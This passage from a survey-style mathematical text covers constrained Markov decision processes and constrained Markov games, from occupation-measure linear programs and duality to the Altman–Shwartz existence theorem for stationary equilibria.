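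Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, call the variational equilibrium the conventional choice among the many equilibria of a game with shared constraints. Engineers use such games to model electric-vehicle charging, electricity markets, communication networks and shared water basins. They need a rule for choosing which equilibrium to implement, and the variational equilibrium has well-developed existence and uniqueness theorems and fast algorithms. Convexity of each player's own problem does not guarantee uniqueness. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* assumes strong monotonicity, a stronger version of Rosen's condition with equal weights, and notes that strong convexity of each player's cost in its own action does not imply it, because strong monotonicity also depends on how the players affect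 one another.

When monotonicity holds only in its weak form, a game can have several variational equilibria, and the one an algorithm finds may depend on where it started. *Tikhonov regularization for monotone v-GNE problems with non-linear constraints* (2026) chooses the variational equilibrium that minimises a secondary criterion, so the result doesn't depend on the algorithm or its starting point. Other work studies how small errors in the data affect an equilibrium. In *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums*, Tang and Zhang (2026) characterise when equilibria and their multipliers move by no more than a fixed multiple of a small change in rewards or constraints. They treat equilibria with common multipliers, which they call "consensus" equilibria, separately.

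The common multiplier is often considered fair because it sets the same shadow price on the shared resource for every player. Hall and colleagues dispute this. Each player compares only its own outcomes, so multiplying one player's reward by 3 does not change the set of constrained Nash equilibria, because that player's multiplier triples too. It does change the variational equilibrium. If player 1 in the example with the two targets multiplies its loss by 3, the variational equilibrium moves from (3/4, 1/4) to (7/8, 1/8), the same result as giving player 1 a weight of 3. Whether that is fair depends on what the factor means. A driver may deserve more of the supply for urgently needing a charged car, but not for reporting the same loss in smaller units. An equal shadow price is a convincing argument for fairness only if the players' rewards are on a common scale, which the definition of a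 constrained Nash equilibrium does not provide.

Hall and colleagues propose first choosing a measure of fairness suited to the comparisons that the available data can support, then finding the equilibrium that does best on it. If there is a single shared constraint, they can search using Rosen's normalized equilibria, since varying the weights traces out the equilibrium set. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) uses the weights more directly in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a common environment. Each agent has a responsibility share, and its multiplier on a shared constraint is proportional to that share. Under regularity conditions, the equilibrium moves smoothly as the shares change while the shared costs stay at their limits. In the two-target example, too, the total stays at 1 and the shares determine how much of the sacrifice each player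 bears.

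## One decision-maker with constraints: why stationary policies are enough

When a player's opponents all use stationary policies, the player is solving a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), so an existence proof for constrained Markov games has to start with that problem. Debreu's argument needs the best replies to form a convex set, which is not obvious for policies. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a player leaves its starting state for good with probability q at each step. Its discounted share of time in that state is 1 if q = 0 and 0.1 if q = 1, but about 0.18 if q = 1/2, well below the midpoint of 0.55. Rewards and costs are linear in the discounted shares of time, and so not in the stationary policy. The theory of CMDPs is based on this change of variables, from policies to shares.

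### From Derman and Klein to Altman

Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2012) dates the first linear programs for Markov decision processes to 1960, when d'Epenoux treated discounted rewards and Manne treated long-run averages. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak trace the constrained theory to Cyrus Derman and Morton Klein, whose 1965 paper *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* showed that linear programming can handle problems with many side constraints. Such problems are difficult for dynamic programming, the usual method, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

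Derman's 1970 book had a chapter on constraints, and Kallenberg and Hordijk developed its ideas for finite state spaces. Borkar's *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (1988) recast the subject as optimisation over a convex set of measures and allowed countably many states. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which most later work cites, brought together the linear programs, their duals and the extensions to infinite state spaces.

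### The occupation measure and its linear program

Let β(s) be the probability that the process starts in state s. The occupation measure of a policy π is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ · P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + γ² · P(s₃ = s, a₃ = a) + … ],

where the probabilities depend on π and β. The entries are non-negative and add up to 1. Since step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹ here and in the discounted reward,

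R(π) = Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) μ(s, a),

and the same holds for each cost.

The entries of μ cannot be arbitrary, because a process can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. Write P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The CMDP becomes a linear program in the numbers μ(s, a): maximise Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) μ(s, a) subject to

- Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) β(s) + γ Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) for every state s (the flow equations)
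- Σₛ,ₐ cᵏ(s, a) μ(s, a) ≤ κᵏ for every constraint k (the cost bounds)
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

Adding the flow equations over all states shows that μ sums to 1, so the program does not need to impose this separately.

To turn a solution into a policy, let μ(s) = Σₐ μ(s, a) be the share of time in state s, and set

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / μ(s) whenever μ(s) > 0.

If μ(s) = 0, the process never visits s under this policy, so we can assign any action there without changing the reward or the costs, as long as the starting distribution and the rest of the policy stay the same.

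### Why memory does not help

Every policy, however it uses the past, has the same occupation measure as some stationary policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a short proof of this for finitely many states and actions, and Borkar proved a more general version.

Take any policy, possibly history-dependent, with occupation measure μ. It satisfies the flow equations, because the probability of being in s at step t + 1 is the sum, over all pairs (s′, a′), of the probability of that pair at step t times P(s | s′, a′). Now define the stationary policy π from μ by the formula above, and let Pπ(s | s′) be the probability that π moves the process from s′ to s in one step. The flow equations become

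μ(s) = (1 − γ) β(s) + γ Σₛ′ Pπ(s | s′) μ(s′).

The time shares that π produces satisfy the same equations, which have only one solution. If two solutions differed by d(s), then d(s) = γ Σₛ′ Pπ(s | s′) d(s′), and the sum of |d(s)| over all states would be at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, that sum must be zero. So π spends the same share of time in each state as the original policy and, by construction, divides that time among the actions in the same way.

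Both policies therefore have the same reward and the same value for every cost. If the original policy was feasible, the stationary one is too, so no history-dependent policy can beat the best stationary policy. The argument also shows that every solution of the flow equations is the occupation measure of some stationary policy, so the linear program is equivalent to the CMDP.

The proof uses the same discount factor for rewards and costs. If the discount factors differ, a single occupation measure no longer determines all the values. The same blog post cites a theorem of Eugene Feinberg that even checking feasibility can then be NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP.

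Discounting also matters. Kallenberg gives an example with long-run average rewards in which no stationary policy is optimal. The process starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. State 2 is absorbing, so the process never leaves it. It gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other states give none. From state 1 the agent must move to 2 or 3, and from state 3 it may stay or move to 2. The long-run share of time in state 2 must lie between 1/4 and 1/2.

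A stationary policy that leaves state 3 with any positive probability ends up in state 2 for certain, which violates the upper bound. One that never leaves state 3 earns at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. The agent achieves the optimum of 1/2 by leaving state 3 with probability 1/9 at the first step and probability 0 afterwards. With discounting, a small constant probability of leaving would achieve the same result, because late departures carry little weight.

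### A worked example

Consider two absorbing states, A and B. At every step, the agent chooses whether to act. Acting has a cost of 1 in either state and gives a reward of 2 in A and 1 in B. Not acting has no cost and gives no reward. The expected discounted cost must be at most 0.3.

Suppose the process starts in A with probability 0.6. Since it never changes state, the flow equations give μ(A) = 0.6 and μ(B) = 0.4. Write x = μ(A, act) and y = μ(B, act). The linear program is to maximise 2x + y subject to x + y ≤ 0.3, with x between 0 and 0.6 and y between 0 and 0.4. Acting in A earns twice as much as acting in B for the same cost, so the solution is x = 0.3 and y = 0. The corresponding policy acts in A with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, never acts in B, and earns 0.6.

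If the agent instead starts in A with probability 0.3, then x = 0.3 accounts for all the time spent in A, so the agent always acts there. The table lists three other starting distributions.

| Probability of starting in A | Probability of acting in A | Probability of acting in B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | any (never visited) | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
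| 0 | any (never visited) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. With constraints, there may be no optimal deterministic stationary policy, and the best policy for one starting distribution may be infeasible for another. When A has probability 0.6, the only feasible deterministic stationary policy is never to act, which earns nothing. Always acting in A is optimal if A has probability 0.3, but if that probability is 0.6, the policy costs 0.6, twice the bound.

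Without the cost bound, the possible pairs (x, y) form a rectangle whose four corners are the four deterministic policies. Borkar proved in general that the occupation measures form a compact convex set whose extreme points come from deterministic stationary policies. A linear objective is highest at a corner, but a cost bound cuts the set and creates new corners along its edges. The optimum (0.3, 0) is one of these new corners, halfway between "never act" and "act only in A", so the optimal policy randomises.

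The number of constraints limits how much randomising is necessary. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints, not counting the sign conditions. Here there are |S| flow equations and K cost bounds, so at most |S| + K variables need to be positive. If the process visits every state, each state needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most K extra actions to randomise over. For average rewards, *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves the matching result that the agent never has to randomise in more than K states, provided every deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent class of states.

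The agent can also get the same averages in other ways. It could toss one coin at the start and then follow "never act" or "act only in A" for ever. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that finite mixtures of deterministic stationary policies, like this one, are sufficient in absorbing models. If γ = 0.5, the agent could instead act in A at the first step only, since that step has half the total weight. This requires no randomising, but it isn't always possible. If γ = 0.1, the first step has weight 0.9, so no deterministic plan can give acting a share of one half.

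These policies have the same expected cost but very different risks. With γ = 0.5 and a start in A, the policy that acts only at the first step always costs 0.5, while the policy that tosses a single coin costs either 0 or 1. The stationary policy tosses a new coin at every step, and its discounted cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Replacing a policy with a stationary one is therefore only guaranteed to preserve expectations.

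Requiring a deterministic stationary policy also makes the computation much harder. The blog post on the reward hypothesis lists reasons to want one, such as accountability and reproducibility, and shows that checking whether a feasible one exists is NP-hard. The proof turns a directed graph with N vertices into a CMDP whose states are the vertices and whose actions are the edges. Each departure from one chosen vertex yields a reward of 1. Two constraints fix the discounted total at the value it has when the agent returns to that vertex every N steps. A deterministic policy can reach this value only by visiting every vertex once every N steps, so finding a feasible policy solves the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

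### Strong duality

The Lagrangian replaces each bound by a price on the cost. For multipliers λᵏ ≥ 0, define

L(π, λ) = R(π) + Σₖ λᵏ (κᵏ − Cᵏ(π)).

The original problem is equivalent to maximising over π the minimum of L over λ, because that minimum is −∞ when π is infeasible. The dual problem reverses the order and minimises over λ the maximum of L over π. Its value is at least that of the original problem, and strong duality means that the two values are equal.

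For one agent with finitely many states and actions, strong duality holds whenever the problem is feasible, because the CMDP is a linear program. Altman proved that it also holds for countable state spaces under suitable conditions. Alatur and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Paternain and coauthors with the result that justifies Lagrangian methods in reinforcement learning. Strong duality fails in Alatur and colleagues' two-player pq game, where the players randomise independently.

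In the example with A at probability 0.6, a price of λ makes acting worth 2 − λ in A and 1 − λ in B. The maximum of L is

0.3λ + 0.6 · max(0, 2 − λ) + 0.4 · max(0, 1 − λ).

This equals 1.6 at λ = 0, falls to 0.9 at λ = 1 and reaches its minimum at λ = 2, where it equals the best policy's reward of 0.6. The multiplier is again a shadow price, since loosening the bound by 0.01 would raise the reward by 0.02.

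Knowing the right λ is not enough to find the policy. At λ = 2, the reward for acting in A equals λ times its cost, so every policy that never acts in B maximises L. These include always acting in A, which has a cost of 0.6, and never acting, which earns nothing. The solution is the one whose cost also equals the allowance. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that this can prevent an algorithm that adjusts the policy and λ together from converging. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy converged when λ changed faster than the policy, but kept swinging between the two deterministic extremes when λ changed more slowly.

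*Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the dual to avoid solving the problem again for each initial distribution. The initial distribution appears only in the dual's objective, so a dual solution for one distribution remains feasible for all others and gives an upper bound on the best reward there. In the example, the dual solution for the distribution where A has probability 0.6 gives an upper bound of 0.6 for every initial distribution. That bound is exact when A has probability 0.3 or more, and too high by 0.1 when A has probability 0.2. The dual bound was the tightest of the three upper bounds the paper compared numerically.

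### The plan looks different from a later state

Bellman's equation solves an unconstrained problem one state at a time. The value V(s) of a state satisfies

V(s) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

and an action that attains the maximum is optimal in s however the process got there. With constraints, the best action in s also depends on how much of the allowance the policy uses elsewhere, and the equation has no term for that.

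The plan for a start in A with probability 0.6 is not optimal when the agent re-evaluates it at the second step. If the state is then A, acting half the time has an expected discounted cost of 0.5, which exceeds the bound of 0.3 and makes the plan infeasible. If the state is B, the plan is feasible but suboptimal, because it earns nothing while acting with probability 0.3 would also be feasible and earn 0.3.

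The original plan was valid because its bound applied to the average over both starts, which let it move the whole allowance to A, where acting earns more. An agent that respects the bound separately from each start acts with probability 0.3 in both states and earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 on average, a fifth less than the plan. Tercan and Ozay prove that this kind of loss is general by showing that the best reward is a concave function of the initial distribution, and is therefore at least the average of the best rewards from the separate states.

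Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) drew attention to the problem with an example about long-run averages, which Chong, Miller and Adaska work through in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The process may spend an expected share of at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states. With probability 1/2 it enters a chain of states where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the more rewarding action makes it spend 10 per cent of its time in bad states. This action satisfies the bound when the expectation is taken from y, but taken from the start the expected share would be 15 per cent, so the agent has to give the action up.

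Chong and colleagues repair Bellman's principle by changing the bound. The unlucky branch contributes 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 points for the branch through y, or 5 per cent of the time once the process is at y. The original policy is optimal at y under this residual bound. They also show that Bellman's equation holds at every state the policy reaches if the reward includes the priced cost. However, the equation does not guarantee feasibility. In the A and B example, both actions in A have the same value under the priced equation, so it cannot determine the probability 0.5.

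Residual bounds can also be absurdly loose. In another of their examples, the agent has a small probability of winning a lottery, and the average chance of going broke must stay low. If the agent doesn't win, as is likely, part of the allowed risk goes unused. The bound after a win is that unused part divided by the probability of winning, which makes it large enough to let the winner squander everything. The optimal policy does so when the probability of winning is below 1/11.

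Haviv's remedy is to require the bound with probability one along every path. This would forbid the squandering, but it makes his own example infeasible because the unlucky branch breaks the bound by itself. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can influence. The right version depends on the bound's purpose. If the bound limits the total across a thousand identical machines, the average matters, and it makes sense to use the allowance where it yields the most reward. The average is the wrong quantity if the bound is there to protect each person who uses one of the machines.

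*Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (Satija, Amortila and Pineau, 2020) instead estimates the cost so far from the current state and adds it to the expected future cost, which gives a separate constraint for each state. These constraints are generally stricter than the original one, so the resulting policy may earn less reward than the optimal policy.

In games, a constrained equilibrium need not be subgame perfect, meaning that its strategies need not remain an equilibrium from every point the game might reach. In unconstrained discounted Markov games, the usual existence proof applies Bellman's equation to each player in every state, so it yields stationary policies that are an equilibrium from every state. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak instead define a constrained equilibrium for a fixed initial distribution, and the one-player example already shows that the same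 policies may not be an equilibrium from a later state. Players must commit to their policies before they learn the initial state. The definition also doesn't restrict what a player does in states that the equilibrium never reaches. This is harmless for a single agent, but in a game another player's deviation can lead to those states, and what happens there affects whether the deviation benefits the player who deviates.

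## Stationary equilibria in finite constrained Markov games, 2000

Altman and Shwartz's 2000 theorem gives conditions under which a game with finitely many states and actions has a constrained Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Their proof uses occupation measures because Bellman's equation cannot handle the constraints.

### The theorem and its conditions

Take a constrained Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions, and a given distribution of the starting state. All players see the current state and everyone's past actions. A stationary constrained Nash equilibrium exists if

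- whatever stationary policies the others use, each player i has a policy that keeps every expected cost Cᵢᵏ strictly below its threshold κᵢᵏ (the Slater condition), and
- in games with long-run averages, every profile of stationary policies produces a Markov chain with a single recurrent class, possibly alongside transient states (the ergodicity condition).

A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves once inside and keeps revisiting. The process eventually leaves a transient state for good. Discounted games need only the Slater condition. Both conditions apply when some players discount and others use long-run averages.

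Later papers differ on which Slater condition Altman and Shwartz used. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2021), in *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games*, attribute to them the form above, in which the strictly feasible policy may depend on what the others play. Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, cite a stronger form, in which a single policy must satisfy the constraints strictly against everything the other player might do.

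The two forms are not equivalent, and the proof needs only the weaker one. Suppose two players choose "on" with probabilities x and y, and player 1 must keep x within 0.1 of y. This amounts to two bounds on expected costs, x − y ≤ 0.1 and y − x ≤ 0.1. Setting x = y satisfies both strictly, but no single x satisfies them against both y = 0 and y = 1.

In applications, the stronger form is often easier to check, because a player may have an action with zero cost, such as not transmitting on a shared channel. Even the weaker form fails if the others can stop a player from meeting its constraints. This happens with the telephone wires that must reach a required transmission rate, if their neighbours can use enough power to drown out the signal. The theorem covers shared constraints as the case in which every player has the same list of constraints, but each player must then be able to satisfy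 the whole list alone. Players in the pq game can do this by never choosing action 2, but a country under a shared emissions cap cannot do it if the others have already exceeded the cap.

With finitely many states and actions, the Slater condition implies a uniform margin. There is some ε > 0 such that, whatever stationary policies the others use, each player has a policy that keeps all its costs at least ε below their thresholds. The Slater condition gives each player a policy with some slack t > 0 against any given profile of the others' stationary policies. Costs vary continuously with that profile, so the same policy leaves slack of at least t/2 against all nearby profiles. The set of profiles is compact, so finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it, and ε can be the smallest of their guaranteed slacks across all players.

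### Best replies as occupation measures

Fix stationary policies φ₋ᵢ for everyone except player i. Whenever the game is in state s, the others draw their actions from the same probabilities, independently of the past. Averaging over these draws gives player i an expected reward for each of its own actions:

r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ φ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. The same averaging gives player i's expected costs and the transition probabilities. Player i therefore faces a CMDP, and its best replies solve the linear program for that CMDP. The unknowns are the shares of time μᵢ(s, aᵢ) that player i spends on each pair of a state and one of its own actions. Write Oᵢ(φ₋ᵢ) for the set of optimal solutions.

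This set is non-empty because the Slater condition provides a feasible point and the feasible measures form a compact set. It is convex because it is the set of optimal solutions to a linear program.

The corresponding policies need not form a convex set. Suppose a player starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 with probability p, otherwise stopping. In state 2, it takes a risky action with probability q and then stops. All policies earn the same reward, and the cost bound is pq ≤ 1/2. The policies (p, q) = (1, 1/2) and (1/2, 1) are both best replies, but their average, (3/4, 3/4), violates the bound.

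Averaging the occupation measures instead gives a feasible policy. The player reaches state 2 with probability 1 under the first policy and 1/2 under the second, and takes the risky action with an overall probability of 1/2 under both. These probabilities average to 3/4 and 1/2, so the matching policy has p = 3/4 and q = (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and pq is still 1/2.

### The closed graph

Kakutani's theorem also requires the best replies to have a closed graph. This means that if μᵢ(m) is a best reply to φ₋ᵢ(m) for every m, and both sequences converge, the limit μᵢ must be a best reply to the limit φ₋ᵢ. Altman and Shwartz derived this from a 1967 paper by George Dantzig, Jon Folkman and Norman Shapiro on how the solutions of an optimisation problem respond to changes in its data.

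A more direct argument follows Debreu's, but here the other players' policies affect the transition probabilities, so the flow equations as well as the cost bounds change along the sequence.

As in the one-shot proof, the limit μᵢ is feasible. If another feasible measure gave player i a higher payoff against φ₋ᵢ, mixing in a little of a strictly feasible measure would produce one that satisfies all the constraints strictly and still gives a higher payoff than μᵢ.

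The mixture may violate the flow equations for φ₋ᵢ(m), so we can't use it directly as a deviation there. Instead, we convert it into a stationary policy for player i to use against φ₋ᵢ(m). For large enough m, this policy's reward and costs are close to those of the mixture, so it is feasible and earns more than μᵢ(m), which contradicts the choice of μᵢ(m) as a best reply.

The last step uses the continuity of discounted rewards and costs in stationary policies. They are continuous because the flow equations are a linear system with exactly one solution for each stationary profile, and that solution varies continuously with the system's coefficients.

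### The fixed point

The map for Kakutani's theorem takes a list of measures (μ₁, …, μₙ), one for each player. Dividing μᵢ(s, aᵢ) by μᵢ(s), the total weight of state s, gives player i's policy φᵢ. The map sends the list to the product of best-reply sets O₁(φ₋₁) × … × Oₙ(φ₋ₙ).

As Jaśkiewicz and Nowak explain, the main difficulty is choosing a domain for this map. The set of occupation measures that a player can produce is not fixed, because it depends on the others' policies. Altman and Shwartz therefore let μᵢ be any probability distribution over player i's state-action pairs, and impose the flow equations only on the best replies. A list of measures in this domain can be inconsistent if, for example, μ₁ and μ₂ give different weights to the same state. Such inconsistency cannot occur at a fixed point, because all the measures then describe the same play.

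The division also does not determine a policy in a state with μᵢ(s) = 0. Allowing every policy there does not always solve the problem. Another player may be able to reach the state by deviating, and that player's best replies then depend on player i's policy there. The union of the best replies to all the possible policies need not be convex.

Jaśkiewicz and Nowak avoid this by first assuming that the game starts in each state s with a positive probability η(s). State s then has a weight of at least (1 − γ)η(s) under any policies, because the first step alone contributes that much. In a finite game, it is enough to restrict the domain to measures that give every state at least this weight. These measures form a compact convex set, and each determines a policy that varies continuously with it.

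Kakutani's theorem gives a list in which every μᵢ belongs to Oᵢ(φ₋ᵢ). Because μᵢ satisfies the flow equations, it is the occupation measure that φᵢ produces against φ₋ᵢ. Therefore φᵢ meets player i's constraints and is a best reply to φ₋ᵢ, so (φ₁, …, φₙ) is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

If some states have a starting probability of zero, we can mix a small amount of the uniform distribution into η. Because the Slater condition holds with a uniform margin, it still holds after a small enough change, so each modified game has a stationary equilibrium. As the change shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges, and by the closed-graph argument its limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

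### Deviations that use memory

No player can gain by switching to a history-dependent policy either. A player whose opponents use stationary policies faces a CMDP, even if it remembers every past state and joint action, and in a CMDP some stationary policy does as well as any history-dependent one.

For the same reason, as Jaśkiewicz and Nowak show, it makes no difference whether the Slater condition requires the strictly feasible reply to be stationary or allows it to depend on the history.

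The argument fails if the opponents use memory. If player 2 punishes player 1 for past actions, the current state no longer determines how player 2 will behave. Such threats may well sustain other equilibria that the theorem does not describe.

### Coupled linear programs

Altman and Shwartz also showed that a stationary profile φ is an equilibrium if and only if, for every player i, the occupation measure of φᵢ solves player i's linear program given φ₋ᵢ. The n programs are coupled because each player's solution enters the coefficients of the others' programs.

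For example, suppose two users share a radio channel. The channel is good (state A) with probability 0.6 and bad (state B) with probability 0.4, and its state never changes. A user who transmits earns 2 in A and 1 in B, whatever the other user does. When both transmit, each has a cost of 1, and each must keep its expected cost at or below 0.175. A silent user has zero cost, so the Slater condition holds.

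Suppose user 2 transmits with probability 1/2 in A and 1/4 in B, and let p and q be user 1's probabilities in the two states. User 1 maximises 1.2p + 0.4q subject to 0.3p + 0.1q ≤ 0.175. The reward is four times the cost, so every policy that uses the whole allowance is optimal and earns 0.7. These policies run from (7/12, 0) to (1/4, 1) and include (1/2, 1/4).

If user 1 also plays (1/2, 1/4), user 2 faces an identical program and its own policy is optimal too, so the pair of policies is an equilibrium. Playing (7/12, 0) would be just as good for user 1, but user 2 could then transmit in B without risking a collision and would want to do so all the time. An optimal solution of one player's program is thus part of an equilibrium only if it keeps the other players' policies optimal.

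### The xy game with a positive threshold

The xy game, in which player 1 earns x and player 2 earns y(2x − 1), has no equilibrium when player 1 must keep xy ≤ 0. It is a constrained Markov game with a single state, and it shows what the Slater condition adds. If player 1's constraint is instead xy ≤ k, with k between 0 and 1/2, the condition holds with margin k, because x = 0 makes xy = 0 for every y.

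Player 1's best reply is x = 1 if y ≤ k and x = k/y if y > k. Player 2's best reply is y = 0 if x < 1/2, y = 1 if x > 1/2, and any y if x = 1/2. In an equilibrium, x cannot be below 1/2, because player 2 would reply with y = 0 and player 1 would then prefer x = 1. It cannot be above 1/2 either, because player 2 would reply with y = 1 and player 1 would have to lower x to k. So x = 1/2, which is a best reply only if k/y = 1/2, or y = 2k. The unique equilibrium is therefore (1/2, 2k).

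As k falls to 0, this equilibrium approaches (1/2, 0). That point satisfies xy ≤ 0 but is not an equilibrium of the game with threshold 0, because when y = 0 player 1 can double its reward by switching to x = 1 without violating the constraint. For positive k, player 1's best reply falls continuously from 1 at y = k to 1/2 at y = 2k. This fall steepens as k shrinks and becomes a jump at k = 0.

The shadow price of the constraint shows the same thing. At the equilibrium, raising the threshold by a small amount d for player 1 alone would let x rise by d/(2k), so the shadow price is 1/(2k). It is 50 when k = 0.01 and grows without limit as k approaches 0.

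A Slater margin puts a cap on such prices. Suppose a policy σ leaves slack of at least ε in every constraint, and let λᵏ be the multipliers in the player's linear program. By strong duality, no policy has a Lagrangian value above the best feasible reward R*, so

R(σ) + ε · Σₖ λᵏ ≤ R*.

The multipliers therefore sum to at most (R* − R(σ))/ε. In the xy game, taking σ to be x = 0 gives R(σ) = 0 and ε = k. Since R* = 1/2, the bound is 1/(2k), which equals the shadow price.

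Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example of a shared constraint with the same defect as the xy game at threshold 0. Two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and must keep (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) at or above 0. Player 1 must choose at least 1/2 if x₂ is slightly above 1/2, and at most 1/2 if x₂ is slightly below it. When x₂ = 1/2, player 1 may choose anything, but no choice satisfies the constraint strictly. If the bound were −k, x₁ = 1/2 would satisfy it strictly against every x₂.

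### Long-run averages

Under the average criterion, a player's reward is the limit of its expected average reward over the first T steps as T grows, and costs work the same way. Early steps then carry no weight, and the flow equations become

μ(s) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′) for every state s,

together with the requirement that μ sum to 1. The starting distribution no longer appears. If a stationary profile produces two recurrent classes, these equations have many solutions, and the actual shares of time depend on the class in which the process ends up. The ergodicity condition leaves only one solution, which again varies continuously with the policies.

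Without ergodicity, a tiny change of policy can have a large effect. Suppose a player in state A moves to an absorbing state B with probability q at each step. The long-run share of time in A is 1 if q = 0 and 0 for every positive q. With discount factor γ, the share is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − q)), which is continuous in q but falls steeply when γ is close to 1. For example, when γ = 0.99, raising q from 0 to 0.01 cuts the share from 1 to about 1/2.

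Without ergodicity, the Slater condition does not guarantee a stationary equilibrium. Kallenberg's one-player example satisfies the condition because its best feasible stationary policy lies strictly between the two bounds. But a policy that changes over time beats every feasible stationary one, so the game has no stationary equilibrium. If only stationary deviations were allowed, the best feasible stationary policy would be an equilibrium.

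*Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2008) points out that equilibrium policies in stochastic games may have to depend on the whole history, even in zero-sum games without constraints. It also mentions that in 1994 Nahum Shimkin solved a zero-sum game with average-cost constraints using highly non-stationary policies.

When ergodicity holds, the result for averages can also be proved from the discounted one. As γ approaches 1, the discounted shares of time converge to the long-run shares, uniformly over all stationary profiles. The Slater condition for averages then implies the condition for discounted costs once γ is close enough to 1, so the discounted games have stationary equilibria. By the closed-graph argument, any limit of these equilibria is an equilibrium for the averages.

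### Games in which one player controls the transitions

In some games, the coupled programs reduce to a single linear program. Altman, Sarkar and Solan (2007), in *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*, study a discounted zero-sum game in which player 1 pays player 2. Both players' actions affect the payments, but only player 2's affect the next state. They allow two types of constraint.

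A realisation-based constraint limits the expected discounted cost incurred during play, as in the constrained Markov games considered so far. A subscription-based constraint limits the sum of d(s, a) · u(a | s) over all states and actions, where u is the player's policy and d(s, a) is the fee for planning to use action a in state s. This sum does not depend on how often the game visits each state. Altman, Sarkar and Solan compare it to a subscription that a customer pays in advance for planned use of a service, so the provider does not have to measure actual use.

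Suppose the game spends 10 per cent of its discounted time in state A and 90 per cent in state B, and a premium action costs 1 in either state. Always using the action in A and never in B has a realised cost of 0.1, while the reverse costs 0.9. The subscription cost is 1 in both cases.

In the main example, the customer is player 1 and has subscription-based constraints, while the service provider is player 2 and has realisation-based ones. Let ρ(s, b) be player 2's occupation measure, and let r(s, a, b) be the payment when the players choose a and b in state s. The expected discounted payment is

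Σ ρ(s, b) · u(a | s) · r(s, a, b),

summed over all states and both players' actions. This is linear in ρ for fixed u and linear in u for fixed ρ, as in a matrix game. Player 1's subscription constraints are linear in u. If player 2's costs depend only on its own actions, its constraints are linear in ρ, and neither player's feasible set depends on what the other does. An equilibrium then exists as long as both sets are non-empty, and the Slater condition is not needed.

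The game reduces to a linear program in two steps. For a fixed u, player 2's best reply solves a linear program, and duality turns that maximisation into an equivalent minimisation over state values and constraint multipliers. Player 1 wants to minimise the payment, so its minimisation over u can be merged with this one. The solution includes player 1's equilibrium policy, and the dual of the merged program gives player 2's. Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg had already derived linear programs of this kind in 1981 for games in which only the player who controls the transitions has constraints.

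If player 2's costs also depend on player 1's actions, the merged program is no longer linear, because it contains products of player 1's probabilities and the dual variables for player 2's constraints. For this case, Altman, Sarkar and Solan assume that player 1 does not care whether player 2 meets its constraints, which matches the definition of an own constraint.

Singh and Hemachandra extend this approach to games that are not zero-sum, with either discounted or average criteria. They require a strictly feasible policy only for player 2, since player 1's subscription constraints do not depend on player 2's behaviour. Their method uses the duality gap, the difference between the objective values of feasible solutions to a linear program and its dual. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when both solutions are optimal. They impose both players' original and dual constraints together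 and minimise the sum of the two gaps. The stationary equilibria correspond exactly to the points where this sum is zero.

The xy game is small enough to write this sum out. Player 1's dual problem is to minimise λk + δ subject to λy + δ ≥ 1, and player 2's is to minimise w subject to w ≥ 2x − 1, with λ, δ and w all non-negative. The sum of the gaps is

(λk + δ − x) + (w − y(2x − 1)).

For positive k, the sum is zero at the equilibrium (1/2, 2k), with λ = 1/(2k) and δ = w = 0. For k = 0, setting x = 0, λ = 1/y and δ = w = 0 makes the sum equal to y. The sum can therefore be as small as we like, but only if λ grows without limit, and it never reaches zero.

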